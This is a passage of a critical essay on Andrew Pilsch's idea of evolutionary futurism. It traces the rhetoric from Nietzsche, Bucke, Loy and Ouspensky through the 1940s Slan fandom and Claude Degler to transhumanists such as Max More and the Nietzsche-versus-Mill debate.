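# Andrew Pilsch's concept of evolutionary futurism

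## What Pilsch means by evolutionary futurism

In the study of rhetoric, evolutionary futurism is a way of talking about the future in which technology changes people themselves and takes them beyond the present limits of the human body, mind and lifespan. Andrew Pilsch, a scholar of rhetoric and science fiction, gave the term this meaning in *Transhumanism* (2017), a history of such talk from the early twentieth century to the 2010s. He is an associate professor at Texas A&M University, and his profile page there lists a 2017 Science Fiction and Technoculture Studies Book Prize for the book.

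The book's title refers to transhumanism, a movement that became organised in the 1970s and seeks to use technology to extend human life and abilities beyond present limits. Pilsch takes the movement's description of itself from Max More, a philosopher and advocate of radical life extension. In 1990 More defined transhumanism as a class of philosophies whose adherents want to use science and technology, guided by "life-promoting principles and values", to continue and speed up "the evolution of intelligent life beyond its currently human form". In a 1996 revision he listed relevant technologies, including life extension, nanotechnology, drugs that act on the brain, "artificial ultraintelligence" and settlements in space.

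More's definition already contains the word "evolution," and Pilsch builds on it. He thinks More and his colleagues inherited a way of speaking that is older than their movement and that others inherited too. To argue this, he has to describe that way of speaking separately from the people who now use it, and he needs the idea of a rhetorical mode to do so.

### Futures made of language

Pilsch argues that because nobody can point to the future, any picture of it is "a linguistic mirage" that speakers put together from scientific knowledge and their own hopes. He therefore proposes to define transhumanism by the language its adherents use to picture the future, and he draws on two works on rhetoric to do so.

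One is a 1983 article by John Poulakos on the Sophists, the professional teachers of public speaking in ancient Greece. Poulakos defines rhetoric as the art of finding, at the right moment, what is fitting to say, and of suggesting what is possible. The Greek term for the possible is *to dynaton*. A speaker who appeals to it works on the listener's wish to be in another place or another time. Pilsch concludes that persuasion need not mean changing someone's mind about a fact. A speaker can also persuade by showing a future that the listener comes to want. (He adds that he is not calling transhumanists Sophists.)

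The other is *The New Rhetoric*, a treatise on argument that Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca first published in French in 1958. Pilsch quotes a sentence from page 154, where they write that the wording of a thought can modify "the reality, the certainty or the importance of the data". In one of their examples, someone remarks, "I met your friend yesterday; he did not mention you." The listener disputes neither fact, but also hears that the friend had the chance to mention him and didn't. In another, "pious sorrow" and "sorrowing piety" contain the same two elements but give them different weight. They also say that in French the present tense makes a statement sound like a law, while the past tense marks a settled fact.

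Pilsch extends this to a writer's recurring choices of word, grammar and figure. When these form a pattern that projects a particular future and turns it into a programme for action, he calls the pattern a rhetorical mode. He attributes this definition to Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca, but the extension is largely his own, since the section he cites deals with negations, conjunctions, tenses and pronouns more or less one sentence at a time. The extension seems reasonable, but it requires more evidence. Anyone can test the effect of a phrase by rewording it, whereas to establish a mode Pilsch has to find the same choices in writers who may never have read one another.

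### The definition and its moves

On page 12 Pilsch describes evolutionary futurism as "a set of rhetorical strategies" for depicting a future where "our machines evolve us beyond our current human limitations". According to Pilsch, a speaker using these strategies presents an evolutionary change in humanity as near, inevitable and welcome, and treats technical objects as its cause. Because such a future is also very strange, the speaker finds ways to make it feel less so. Here Pilsch borrows from the philosopher Timothy Morton, who sees rhetorical modes as techniques "for summoning the alien".

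In evolutionary futurism, technology changes how long people live, what shape they have and how they think. Transhumanists call the resulting being posthuman. Most popular science fiction instead gives new technology to people who are much as they always were. Pilsch's examples are the starship in *Star Trek* and the door that "dilated" at the start of Robert Heinlein's novel *Beyond This Horizon* (1942).

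More's short text *A Letter to Mother Nature* illustrates these moves. He wrote it in August 1999, read it at a biotechnology conference in Berkeley, California, and reposted it in 2009 with a note that he was revising it. Writing as humanity's spokesman, he thanks Nature for language, reason and a long life, complains that she has "in many ways done a poor job", and declares seven amendments to the "human constitution".

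More presents the change as near, promising it "over the coming decades", whereas Nature, he says, lost interest in human evolution some 100,000 years ago. Technical objects appear throughout the amendments. Genetic alterations and synthetic organs are to end ageing, a "metabrain" of networked sensors and processors is to supplement the neocortex, and under the seventh amendment people will build their technology into themselves. Pilsch counts several of these items among the movement's topoi, or stock themes.

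More makes the change seem desirable largely through political vocabulary. He calls ageing and death a "tyranny" and says people have been "slaves" to their genes. Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca point out that a negative sentence is always a response to an affirmation, real or imagined, by someone else. More's "We will no longer tolerate" therefore implies that people have tolerated death until now, as if they could choose to end it.

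More's text feels familiar because it takes the form of a grown child's letter home. More apologises for disturbing his mother, jokes that Father is never around, promises to make her proud, and announces that humanity has reached its "childhood's end". Pilsch recognises this phrase as the title of Arthur C. Clarke's 1953 novel, in which alien Overlords oversee humanity's passage into a state of pure energy. The phrase presents a break in the history of the species as a kind of growing up, which every reader has done or is doing.

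Inevitability fits the letter least well. Children do grow up whether or not they decide to, and the long run of sentences beginning "We will" sounds like a forecast. But More also writes "We have decided", and he makes later changes depend on people's own values and on what technology allows, so he is stating a resolution, which could fail. The Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology reports that transhumanists in general regard the acceleration of technology as inevitable, while Humanity+'s *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, a statement from within the movement, stresses that progress is possible and desirable but explicitly denies that it is inevitable. Perhaps transhumanists have dropped the doctrine and kept the metaphors. Inevitability looks more like a tone that varies from text to text than a fixed ingredient of the mode.

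Pilsch's formula and More's letter also differ over who does the evolving: in the formula our machines evolve us, while in the letter "we" do it, with machines as our tools. Pilsch notices this and reads the letter as a demand for control over a previously blind process. But his introduction describes people both as under evolutionary pressure from devices they built for convenience and as taking charge of their own evolution, and he does not say how much of each the rhetoric requires.

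### A case from outside the movement

Pilsch's first example of the mode predating transhumanism is John von Neumann, a mathematician who died well before the movement began. His 1945 report on a computer called the EDVAC led to the basic design of most computers in use today. In his last years he worked on what he called automata theory, a common account of living and computing systems. He proposed that any sufficiently complex process consists of elementary units that are to some extent independent. The theorist studies how each unit works by itself, and then how the units together produce the behavior of the whole.

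This had a practical side, because the vacuum tubes in early computers failed often. Arthur Burks, who edited von Neumann's papers on automata, reports that von Neumann hoped to organise unreliable tubes into a computer more reliable than its parts, and so achieve machine intelligence with the components then available.

Pilsch is interested in how the theory changed descriptions of the body. If one account covers both cells and circuits, life begins to look like a pattern of information that could pass from one to the other. In a 1987 manifesto for the study of artificial life, Christopher Langton replaced von Neumann's word "machine" with "algorithm", meaning the logic of an automaton, whatever its material. Once life is seen as an algorithm, someone can propose to improve it or to run it on other hardware, as later transhumanists did when they wrote of uploading minds into computers.

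Pilsch's reading of von Neumann is persuasive as the history of an idea, but thin as an example of the whole rhetorical mode. The passage he quotes from von Neumann concerns units and wholes, and doesn't promise that human beings will change. The "near-future evolutionary leap" is Pilsch's inference. The remark that would best support his reading, "life is a process which can be abstracted away from any particular medium", is widely attributed to von Neumann, but Pilsch reports in a note on page 209 that he could find no source for it and that it may be apocryphal. He explains that much of what is known about von Neumann's larger ambitions for automata comes from the recollections of colleagues. It is safer to credit von Neumann with one topos, the body as information, than to count him as an evolutionary futurist, and Pilsch's own description of the late work as a "rhetorical precursor"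 is about right.

### Technology inside the body

A rival account is that evolutionary futurism is a modern form of religion. The historian David Noble argued in *The Religion of Technology* (1997) that since the Middle Ages people in the West have expected practical inventions to help restore a perfection that humanity had lost. He traced this expectation through nuclear weapons, space travel, artificial intelligence and genetic engineering. Noble does not discuss transhumanism, but it would fit his argument well.

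Pilsch accepts much of Noble's argument but argues that transhumanists moved the technology into the body and promised literal transcendence. He describes the move into the body as humanity going "from tool user to tool imbiber". Most of the machines Noble discusses are outside the body and satisfy the religious wish only by resemblance, so that a rocket rises as the saints rose and an atomic bomb ends the world as God does in Revelation. A treatment that stopped ageing would work inside the body and actually give the patient a longer life. Pilsch cites the biologist Aubrey de Grey, who suggested in 2005 that a person might stay between the biological ages of 20 and 25 indefinitely. De Grey thought the technology for living a thousand years might be less than 25 years away.

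The contrast with Noble is less sharp than Pilsch makes it. Noble's list includes genetic engineering, which works inside the body. A thousand years without ageing is also some way short of the literal immortality that Pilsch describes, since accidents would still kill people. The remaining difference is that life extension is offered to each listener for his or her own body, whereas with a space programme the public is invited to admire a journey that very few will make.

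Such an offer works best if listeners can recognise themselves in the being they are to become. Pilsch leaves this kind of identification out of his definition and introduces it on page 9, through the bioethicist Nicholas Agar, a critic of radical enhancement. Agar uses the term "veridical engagement" for what spectators can accurately imagine themselves doing as they watch someone else perform. When the sprinter Usain Bolt breaks a record, spectators can still imagine a human body doing it, even if not their own. The Flash, a comic-book hero, runs too fast for the eye to follow and sometimes runs through time, which nobody can imagine doing. Robotic legs that made everyone as fast as Bolt would therefore be near the limit of what Agar accepts, and legs that matched the Flash's speed would be well beyond it.

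Agar means this distinction as an ethical limit, but Pilsch uses it mainly to show how far beyond that limit transhumanists want to go. He says many of them find such arguments nostalgic. The distinction also points to a difficulty for anyone who speaks in this mode, because listeners recognize less of themselves in a more radical future and have more trouble seeing why they should want it. More addresses this problem by writing politely, as a grown child to his mother. The science fiction fans of the 1940s who saw themselves in the mutants of A. E. van Vogt's novel *Slan* found a bolder solution.

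### Evolution without a goal

A biologist might object to this vocabulary. In natural selection, organisms vary, and inherited variations that help them reproduce become more common. The process has no aim, so there is no "beyond" for a species to reach. Andrew Askland, of Arizona State University's law college, makes this case in *The Misnomer of Transhumanism as Directed Evolution* (2011). According to the abstract in ASU News' *Professor's article published in international journal*, he argues that most theories of evolution give it no goal, while transhumanism consists entirely of goals. Transhumanists, on his account, want to cut humanity off from its evolutionary past and engineer what comes next, and calling this evolution makes their choices sound unavoidable.

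This seems correct as biology, and More's usage supports it. In Metanexus' *H+: True Transhumanism*, he writes that further human evolution depends increasingly on the products of our minds, and he expects technology to leave our chromosomes "almost vestigial". In this usage, "evolution" has come to mean cumulative improvement by design.

The objection does little to weaken Pilsch's definition, because the definition describes how people persuade. A historian who does not expect the world to end can still show that preachers promised it would. If transhumanists use the prestige of evolution to promote a purposeful project, Pilsch has identified a real habit of speech, and Askland's complaint that they falsely present the project as inevitable is independent evidence for part of that habit.

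Pilsch also hopes that the rhetoric can revive utopian politics, an ambition he draws from the critic Fredric Jameson, and he sometimes relies on the biology himself. His first chapter discusses the dispute over units of selection (whether selection acts on genes, organisms or groups). Darwin had wondered how self-sacrifice could spread when the bravest men often died childless, and suggested that tribes with many such men would defeat tribes with few. Pilsch uses this to challenge Richard Dawkins's "selfish gene", which is reasonable, since biologists have long argued over group selection. He then asks, on page 58, whether "cosmic consciousness", a mystical sense of oneness with the universe, might itself be a unit of selection for evolutionary futurism. A unit of selection has to vary, reproduce and pass on its traits, and Pilsch does not show that a state of awareness does any of these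 things.

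## From modernist writers to science fiction fans, 1901 to 1947

The phrase "cosmic consciousness" comes from Richard Bucke, a former asylum director who published a book with that title in 1901. Pilsch places it near the beginning of evolutionary futurism, along with Friedrich Nietzsche's older idea of the *Übermensch*.

### Names for what comes next

Early translators rendered *Übermensch* as "superman", which suggests one strong man dominating everyone else. Pilsch prefers a reading by the philosopher Ullrich Haase, which he retells on page 33. Haase imagines an ape thinking about a future after its species has ended. The ape cannot describe the creature that will follow, but it can name it "the overape". Looking back, we know that the overape was the human being. Nietzsche likewise uses *Übermensch* to name whatever follows us, without describing it.

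Pilsch makes a strong claim for this blank. People have always wanted longer and better lives, he says, but nobody could imagine a future that breaks with the human altogether until Nietzsche had described the human as a limit. (Transhumanists later quarrelled over whether to count him as a forerunner.)

Bucke described the next stage of human evolution as a state of mind. He thought that animals have simple consciousness and that humans also have self-consciousness, the ability to reflect on their own thoughts. He believed that a few people, including the Buddha and Jesus, had gone on to cosmic consciousness, an awareness of "the life and order of the universe" that came with joy and a heightened moral sense. Bucke borrowed a verb for this change from Dante, who wrote in the *Paradiso* of being "transhumanized" so that he could see Heaven. Pilsch says this does not make Dante or Bucke a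 transhumanist, but he thinks it connects the mystic's wish to get past the limits of the mind with the later wish to get past those of the body.

Pilsch uses "inner transhumanism" for the strand in which people expect the mind or spirit to evolve as well as the body. His two main cases are a poet and an occultist.

### Loy and Ouspensky

Before the First World War, the poet and painter Mina Loy lived in Florence among the Italian Futurists, who celebrated speed, machines and violence. In 1910 their leader, F. T. Marinetti, predicted a cruel and warlike "nonhuman, mechanical species, built for constant speed". Loy had affairs with Marinetti and another Futurist, Giovanni Papini, and by the end of 1914 she was attacking the movement's ideas about women.

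In her "Aphorisms on Futurism" (1914), she writes that the coming change will take place in the mind, and tells the reader to "let the Universe flow into your consciousness". "Parturition", from the same year, follows a woman through labour. At the height of the pain, the woman recognises herself in a cat giving birth and sees the same stir of life in the flies on a dead animal. She feels absorbed into "cosmic reproductivity". Pilsch reads the poem as an account of Bucke's third stage, reached through an experience that the Futurist men thought beneath them.

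In *Songs to Joannes*, a cycle that Loy began publishing in 1915, the characters of one song become machines with "steel eyes". In another, "unnatural selection" breeds sons and daughters who "jibber at each other" in words nobody can interpret. Pilsch reads these children as posthumans, as incomprehensible to their parents as we would be to Haase's ape. That reading may be too solemn, since Loy's lines begin with evolution falling foul of "sexual equality" and work at least as well as a sour joke about men and women who cannot understand each other. The critic Janet Lyon, whom Pilsch follows for much of his account, reads the cycle as fragments of a love affair, some of it real and some only possible.

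Lyon also thinks Loy opposed the Futurists' enthusiasm for Nietzsche. Pilsch argues that she objected only to men who believed they were already supermen, and he has biographical evidence for this. Loy's biographer, Carolyn Burke, shows that Loy read Nietzsche widely. Loy also recalled that a circle of occultists she met in 1903 had unsettled her with their "somewhat sinister conviction of being supermannish".

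P. D. Ouspensky was an occultist who had trained as a mathematician. In *A New Model of the Universe*, which Pilsch dates to 1917, he complained that European science studies man as a finished creature. He preferred to think of man as a grain or a larva, which exists to become something else. He thought this change required deliberate work on consciousness and the emotions, and he looked for methods in magic and in the initiation rites of ancient Greece. He believed that ecstasy gave people a glimpse of the result, but that they could not describe it afterwards and even art conveyed it only feebly. He concluded that the superman would have to be a magician or a saint, and could not be a great businessman or scientist.

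Ouspensky is hard to fit into Pilsch's own definition, which says that evolutionary futurists present the change as inevitable and treat machines as its cause. Ouspensky wrote that evolution "is not assured for anyone or for anything", and he made fun of people who reasoned that since evolution exists, everything must get better. Machines play almost no part in his scheme, and Pilsch concedes on page 52 that this "magical" version stresses consciousness at the expense of technology. Without inevitability and machines, only the conviction that humanity is unfinished and that its successor will seem strange to us remains. Loy and Ouspensky share that conviction with Max More, but many mystics hold it too.

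Whether or not Loy and Ouspensky belong in the history, Pilsch also uses them to criticize some transhumanists, who expect to upload their minds into computers and carry on much as before. Both writers assumed that a changed being would have a changed mind, which we would struggle to understand now. The criticism seems fair for anyone who promises a new body without considering how the mind would change with it.

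### *Slan* and its readers

Pilsch then moves from mysticism to American science fiction magazines. In the magazines Hugo Gernsback edited from the 1920s, the typical hero was an amateur inventor, and writers expected better machines to make a better society. By the end of the 1930s, Pilsch argues, writers had begun to suspect that people were the obstacle. John W. Campbell, editor of *Astounding Science Fiction*, encouraged his authors to write about humans who had evolved further, and they produced so many of these stories that Pilsch calls the period the Superman Boom.

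His main example is *Slan*, the first novel by A. E. van Vogt. Bibliographies say its serialisation in *Astounding* began in 1940, not 1939 as Pilsch writes. The hero, Jommy Cross, is a boy from a hunted race called slans, who can read minds and are stronger and cleverer than ordinary people. After the police kill his mother, Jommy grows up in hiding, builds an arsenal, including a car van Vogt calls a "battleship on wheels", and searches for others of his kind.

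Where the slans came from matters to Pilsch's argument. He writes that scientists bred them and that they are named after their supposed creator, Samuel Lann. But according to Fancyclopedia, an encyclopedia of science fiction fandom that fans began compiling in the 1940s, they turn out to be natural mutations, though with nervous systems suited to "mechanistic civilization". If so, the best-known novel of the Superman Boom has plenty of machines in it, but they don't cause the slans' evolution.

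As persuasion, though, *Slan* handles a problem that the politeness of More's letter to Mother Nature could only soften. The stranger a future being is, the less of themselves readers can see in it. Nobody who bought *Astounding* knew what it was like to read minds, but plenty of them knew what it was like to be young and bright among neighbours who found them odd. Van Vogt lets these readers recognise Jommy by his loneliness before offering them his powers. He also presents telepathy as a cure for that loneliness. When Jommy finally meets another slan, Kathleen Layton, their "two streams of thought seemed one".

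In a 1998 article on superman stories, the critic Brian Attebery finds this appeal less admirable. He thinks van Vogt flattered readers into seeing themselves as secret superhumans. He also calls the Nietzschean superman "the antithesis of utopia", because in utopian fiction a whole society improves together, whereas the superman evolves apart from everyone else and comes back to lead them. Pilsch answers that the slans have to find one another and organise, so van Vogt's subject is a persecuted group showing the way to the rest of humanity.

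Attebery's reading of the novel is more convincing than Pilsch's. Pilsch admits that Jommy hopes to use telepathy to control the minds of the people who hate him, and in Fancyclopedia's summary the slans have already worked their way into control of the Earth's government. The slans are organised, but a minority that secretly rules the majority for its own good is an odd model for a utopia. Pilsch's argument is stronger when he discusses the novel's readers.

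### A house in Battle Creek

Fans took a slogan from the novel, "fans are slans". One fan, Dal Coger, later recalled a party at the home of Al and Abby Lu Ashley in Battle Creek, Michigan, where the guests talked about sharing an apartment house and named the plan Slan Center. Someone had already asked whether fans might be slans, a mutation from ordinary humanity. "No one took the idea seriously, of course," Coger wrote. But the fans were serious about living together, because friends and workmates raised their eyebrows at talk of science fiction.

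The Ashleys set out the plan in their fanzine (an amateur magazine), *En Garde*, in June 1943. They thought they could buy a city block for three to five thousand dollars. Modern homes and apartments would stand around its edge, and a communal building in the middle would hold a library, a meeting hall, a publishing office, the central heating and perhaps an electric plant. They put a price only on the land, but practical details like the heating suggest they were doing more than daydreaming about being mutants.

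A smaller version followed that autumn. According to Fancyclopedia's *1943 Michiconference*, between 30 October and 1 November about 22 people came to the opening of Slan Shack, the house that the Ashleys shared with Walt Liebscher and Jack Wiedenbeck. Pilsch presents Slan Center as growing out of the shared house, but these dates show that the plan for Slan Center came first.

Slan Shack became a meeting place for fans who could travel in wartime. Pilsch reads it and Slan Center as an attempt to live out the novel. One of his main pieces of evidence is Al Ashley's remark that "the average fan enjoys intellectual superiority over the average man", which he takes from the fan historian Harry Warner Jr. Pilsch suggests that some fans thought they might be a new evolutionary leap.

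The remark means something different in its original setting, where it was part of a retreat from the slogan. It comes from the December 1943 issue of *En Garde*, in which Ashley and Ashley (1943) answered readers who had written in about the plan. They apologised for writing the June article too hastily and said they had never thought fans were the cream of the planet's intellectual crop. They allowed that fans were brighter than average, but said that other select groups were too, and that some of those were brighter than fans.

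Their readers also disagreed. The Ashleys summarised replies from eight of them, and only Raym Washington clearly endorsed "fans are slans". Norm Stanley rejected it but thought the housing plan feasible. Lynn Bridges considered fans ordinary people with a hobby, Trudy Kuslea doubted that such individualists could live together, and Fran Laney wanted one very large apartment building run on "a sort of communistic basis".

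Fans already wanted to live together before van Vogt's *Slan* gave them a name and a joke for it. Fancyclopedia's *Science fiction houses* includes an account from about 1944 that traces the dream of sharing a home and expenses back to at least 1938, before *Slan* appeared in any magazine. Fans in London also shared a flat before the Battle Creek fans shared their house. The same account attributes such houses to the sociability of fandom and to fans growing old enough to support themselves, and Pilsch himself mentions the wartime housing shortage.

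Fancyclopedia's *Fans are slans* denies that fans really believed they were superhuman, but suggests that the thought, even as a joke, comforted self-educated people in blue-collar jobs. Taking comfort in it was a mild and useful way of identifying with a posthuman. The fans' response also supports Pilsch against Attebery in one respect, since these readers used a story about a lonely superman as a reason to look for company.

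### The Cosmic Circle

In 1943 Claude Degler, a young man from Newcastle, Indiana, hitchhiked around the United States recruiting for the Cosmic Circle, a union of everyone with a "cosmic outlook". In his newsletters he called for a "fanationalism" with its own literature, music and history, and for "books for fan children". He announced in earnest the arrival of a new race, *Homo cosmens*, and wrote, "We believe that we are actual mutations of the species." He offered members free holidays at a Cosmic Camp on land in Arkansas.

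He had far fewer followers than he claimed. According to Fancyclopedia's *Cosmic Circle*, he turned names and addresses from magazine letter columns into clubs, most of which existed only on paper. The clubs included the Muncie Mutants and the Valdosta Philosophers. He also enrolled fans who had merely listened to him politely. The last active fan to support him was Raym Washington, the one reader who had told the Ashleys that fans were slans.

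The breeding programme, for which fans best remember him, is harder to establish. Warner described the camp as a place "where fans would make love and rise above humanity", and a Fancyclopedia entry from about 1944 reports that townspeople had stopped Degler from starting the super-race with a teenage girl. Pilsch relies on such accounts and quotes no passage in which Degler himself proposes breeding. The notice he does quote lists fishing and hunting as the camp's attractions. As Pilsch points out, fans who despised Degler wrote most of his history, so their accounts may be unreliable. But Degler did declare in print that he and his readers were a new race.

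A copy of Degler's newsletter reached Ray Palmer, the editor of *Amazing Stories*. Palmer thought the declaration of a super-race sounded like Nazism, and he announced that fans would no longer appear in his letter columns or receive original artwork to auction at their gatherings. Some defiant fans said good riddance to Palmer's magazines and asked what right he had to dictate to fandom, where people had already voiced all of Degler's ideas in some form. Others feared that more magazines would cut them off, and hurried to tell Palmer that Degler did not speak for them. They began proceedings to expel Degler from the Fantasy Amateur Press Association, and he let his membership of the Los Angeles club lapse.

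Pilsch treats the comparison with Nazism as the turning point, and suggests that it also ended Slan Center. The comparison probably hastened Degler's expulsion, but fans had other grievances, several of them earlier. Two New York fans accused him of taking fanzines from their collections. T. Bruce Yerke of Los Angeles, who worried about how outsiders would see the newsletters, wrote a ten-page report calling for a ban unless Degler reformed. Fancyclopedia's *Report to Science Fiction Fandom* lists Al Ashley and his housemates among those who approved it. When Degler arrived at Slan Shack in October with sixty cents and nowhere to sleep, the Ashleys refused to lend him anything. They were still discussing sites and finances for Slan Center in December, so he had not put an end to the idea by then. Fancyclopedia's *Battle Creek, MI* records that the whole group moved to Los Angeles in 1945.

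Degler reappeared in Philadelphia in 1947, under a false name and two months early for a convention, and published a magazine about flying saucers. Fancyclopedia's *Claude Degler* reports that people at the local club did not recognise him, and one thought he was the quietest and best-behaved person there.

### How close to eugenics?

In *Self-help supermen*, the 2014 article that became this chapter of his book, Pilsch wrote that fanationalism echoed the nationalist rhetoric of European fascism "whether intentionally or not". In the book he goes further and finds connections to Nazism at the core of the whole Superman Boom. He interprets the Ashleys' remark that "in union there is undoubted strength" as Nazi sloganeering, and calls the remark as alarming as anything Degler wrote. This reading is unconvincing, because the saying is an old proverb and a favourite of trade unionists, and the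 Ashleys were trying to persuade people to share a heating plant.

The link with eugenics is firmer and predates the fans. Pilsch says Loy was initially drawn to the Futurists' eugenic ideas, and Lyon describes her "Aphorisms" as eugenic individualism. Ouspensky held that evolution can only be "evolution of the few". In each case, the writer starts by saying that humanity will change and ends up saying that certain people already have, or are about to.

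How dangerous that is depends on how the superior few are supposed to have become superior. Ouspensky's came to it through training, which others could take up. Slans are born, and so were Degler's mutants, and anyone who wants more of a kind of person that can only be born will sooner or later think about who should have children with whom. A transhumanist who promises a drug or an implant can at least say that everybody may have one. The pull towards eugenics is therefore strongest where the machines in Pilsch's definition have dropped out and heredity has taken their place. (Genetic engineering, which is both a machine and a way of choosing heredity, would need separate treatment.)

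Pilsch is oddly sympathetic to Degler. He borrows from the literary theorist Lee Edelman, who argued in *No Future* (2004) that politicians of every kind appeal to the Child, and so reproduce the present order in the name of the future. Edelman opposes this with queer sexuality, which does not aim at reproduction. Pilsch sees Degler as a similarly disruptive figure and suggests that fans recoiled from his unconventional sexuality. But Degler was deeply committed to the Child, since he wanted to breed a master race and was already planning books for its children. Fans also had a simpler reason for disgust. The fan Jack Speer later investigated Degler and found that he had been forced to leave Newcastle in 1942 over sexual relations with a minor.

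### Descent or resemblance

Pilsch calls transhumanism an "heir" of evolutionary futurism, which implies that something passed from earlier people to later ones. But he describes his method as staging "conversations" between older and current texts, which a critic can do even if the writers never heard of each other.

Some of Pilsch's links are solid. Loy read Nietzsche, Ouspensky wrote a commentary on Nietzsche, and the fans in Battle Creek took their vocabulary from van Vogt. Other links rest only on similarity. Pilsch uses Bucke to interpret Loy but cites no evidence that she had read Bucke. Degler said that his Circle was "promoting cosmic consciousness", which is Bucke's phrase, but by 1943 he could have picked it up almost anywhere. The novelist Philip K. Dick is the only person in these chapters who plainly joins the mystical strand to the science fiction. He used Bucke's theory to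 try to explain a series of visions he had in 1974, and decided that he was "like a Slan. (The next step up)". Dick is good evidence that a reader could combine the two, but he did so thirty years after the Superman Boom.

Dates pose a similar problem for Pilsch's account of Campbell and van Vogt. He argues that they wanted to produce real supermen as well as fictional ones, and he cites their enthusiasm for Dianetics, L. Ron Hubbard's system for improving the mind. Van Vogt was the first treasurer of Hubbard's group. But Campbell published Hubbard's article in May 1950, and Pilsch reports that professional interest in superman stories began to cool around 1943. The enthusiasm may have grown out of the stories, and if so, it cannot explain why the two men produced them.

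The widest gap in Pilsch's history is between the fans and the movement that formed in the 1970s. He says that the projects *Slan* inspired document the early days of transhumanism in the United States, but he names no later transhumanist who lived in a fan house, joined the Cosmic Circle or took an idea from either. More's borrowing of "childhood's end" shows that the movement took at least some of its phrases from science fiction. To show that it also took its way of arguing from there, Pilsch would need to identify people who had absorbed these stories and then wrote the movement's founding books.

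## How transhumanism inherited the rhetoric after 1970

Robert Ettinger has the most visible link with the older supermen of anyone who wrote the movement's founding books. He invented cryonics, the practice of freezing the dead in the hope that doctors will one day revive them, and in 1972 he published *Man into Superman*. As Brett Carollo notes in *Nietzsche and Transhumanism* (2022), Ettinger used "the superman" for the being that transhumanists now call posthuman, and he credited Nietzsche with making the word popular. Pilsch is looking for an inherited way of arguing rather than the origin of a word, so he turns to Ettinger's tone.

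### Change as common sense

In his bestseller *Future Shock* (1970), Alvin Toffler warned that people who undergo "too much change in too short a time" suffer from a "disease of change", and he expected a "massive adaptational breakdown". Ettinger's book followed in 1972, and *UpWingers*, by the futurist FM-2030, in 1973. Pilsch suggests that both men were answering Toffler, which would explain why early transhumanists so often sound either soothing or exasperated. Pilsch quotes neither of them on Toffler, so this is a guess based on the dates, though a reasonable one.

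Ettinger complained that much of the world would not concede that it is better to be rich than poor, bright than dull, strong than weak and free than regimented, "or even that it is better to live than to die". A reader who accepts the first four items will probably accept the fifth, and anyone who doubts the value of living forever then seems to be defending poverty and stupidity. But the fifth item is ambiguous. Nearly everyone would rather live than die this week, but it does not follow that they want to live for a thousand years, or to spend them as a superman.

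Ettinger's future is strange only in its length. To make the thousand years attractive, he filled them with pleasures his readers already knew: soft grass, a cool drink, a winter on a Pacific beach, a year of Bach and Mozart "or Simon and Garfunkel".

By 1990 Max More was trying to turn the attitude into a rational philosophy. He favoured critical rationalism, the view that we should hold even our firmest beliefs open to criticism. More recalls in *The Overhuman in the Transhuman* (2010) that he opened a 1994 talk on the subject with Nietzsche's remark about having the courage to attack one's own convictions. But his own prose expressed less doubt. The historian Elise Bohan points out in *Nietzsche and Transhumanism* that his founding essay of 1990 ends with "No more gods, no more faith, no more timid holding back", and that the initials of his "Extropian Principles" spelled BEST DO IT.

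Pilsch needs the distinction between a philosophy and a rhetorical mode. Max More insists that transhumanism is a philosophy, whose claims can be tested for truth and consistency. Pilsch studies it as a rhetorical mode, which two transhumanists can share even if they disagree about ethics. Transhumanists have disagreed at length, mostly about their intellectual predecessors.

### Mill or Nietzsche

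Nick Bostrom started the argument in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) with a few sentences on Nietzsche. Nietzsche, he wrote, was thinking of personal growth and cultural refinement in exceptional individuals, and had no technological transformation in mind. Transhumanists care about individual liberty and the welfare of all sentient beings, so Bostrom placed them at least as near to John Stuart Mill, the English liberal and utilitarian. (Utilitarians judge actions by how much welfare they produce.)

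The philosopher Stefan Sorgner replied in 2009 that transhumanism and Nietzsche's philosophy are fundamentally alike. Nietzsche thought that both human nature and human values change, and although he was vague about how the *Übermensch* would arise, he did not exclude technology. Michael Hauskeller sided with Bostrom in *Nietzsche, the Overhuman and the Posthuman* (2010). Max More held that transhumanism can be either utilitarian or Nietzschean. He said that a utilitarian transhumanist has a duty to raise everyone up, while a Nietzschean one would do it out of an overflow of power or health, and that neither "can plausibly claim to be the true transhumanism". He also testified that Nietzsche had directly influenced his own founding essay, a claim Sorgner had not made.

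Bohan counts at least eighteen articles and chapters on the question and thinks most of the fuss is unnecessary. She accepts More's testimony but calls it the only direct line of influence anyone has firmly established, and she rates Nietzsche a "weak proto-transhumanist". Ettinger might be a second line, although crediting Nietzsche with popularising a word shows less influence than adopting his idea.

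The debate was heated partly because transhumanists worried about their reputation. Sorgner suspected that Bostrom wanted to distance the movement from Nietzsche, whom the public associates with the Nazis. Mill is certainly a less controversial ancestor to claim. Pilsch sees the same worry in several of the replies to Sorgner.

Pilsch thinks the participants in the debate were comparing doctrines when they should have asked where the idea of a posthuman future came from (pp. 26–29). He grants that a transhumanist can hold Mill's ethics or Nietzsche's. But he argues that a utilitarian can justify only improvement, and could not have arrived at the idea that we will "soon become unrecognizable to ourselves through our technology". He thinks Nietzsche was necessary for that break with the human.

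Only part of this follows. Wanting more total welfare is not the same as wanting a new kind of being, so the break with the human is an extra idea. But utilitarians count the pleasure and pain of anything that can feel, so they have no reason to stop at humans. If some other creature would be much happier than we are, they have a reason to bring it into existence. David Pearce, whom Pilsch himself describes as a utilitarian, argues from such premises for a world of "life-loving super-beings".

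Pilsch could answer that Pearce wrote a century after Nietzsche and found the idea already available. That would make the claim one about history. Carollo's paper separates two questions that the disputants treated as one, whether two philosophies agree and whether one influenced the other. Nietzsche despised utilitarians, but a reader can still borrow from both. To show that Nietzsche was indispensable, Pilsch would have to rule out other obvious sources. Darwin had already described species giving way to other species, which is all that Haase's ape needs to imagine an overape. Pilsch also gives prominence to Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, whose ideas he traces to the philosopher Henri Bergson and to Christian theology. Nietzsche was one source of the break, and an important one for More, but Pilsch has not shown that he was indispensable.

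### Bliss, Omega and the Singularity

In his third chapter (pp. 103–137), Pilsch complains that transhumanists make it sound easy to stop being human. He uses a scene from Charles Stross's novel *Singularity Sky* (2003), in which people who can suddenly have anything ask for food and guns but never for advice. One makes himself a new body that is half rabbit and half battle tank. Others add more parts than their nervous systems can control.

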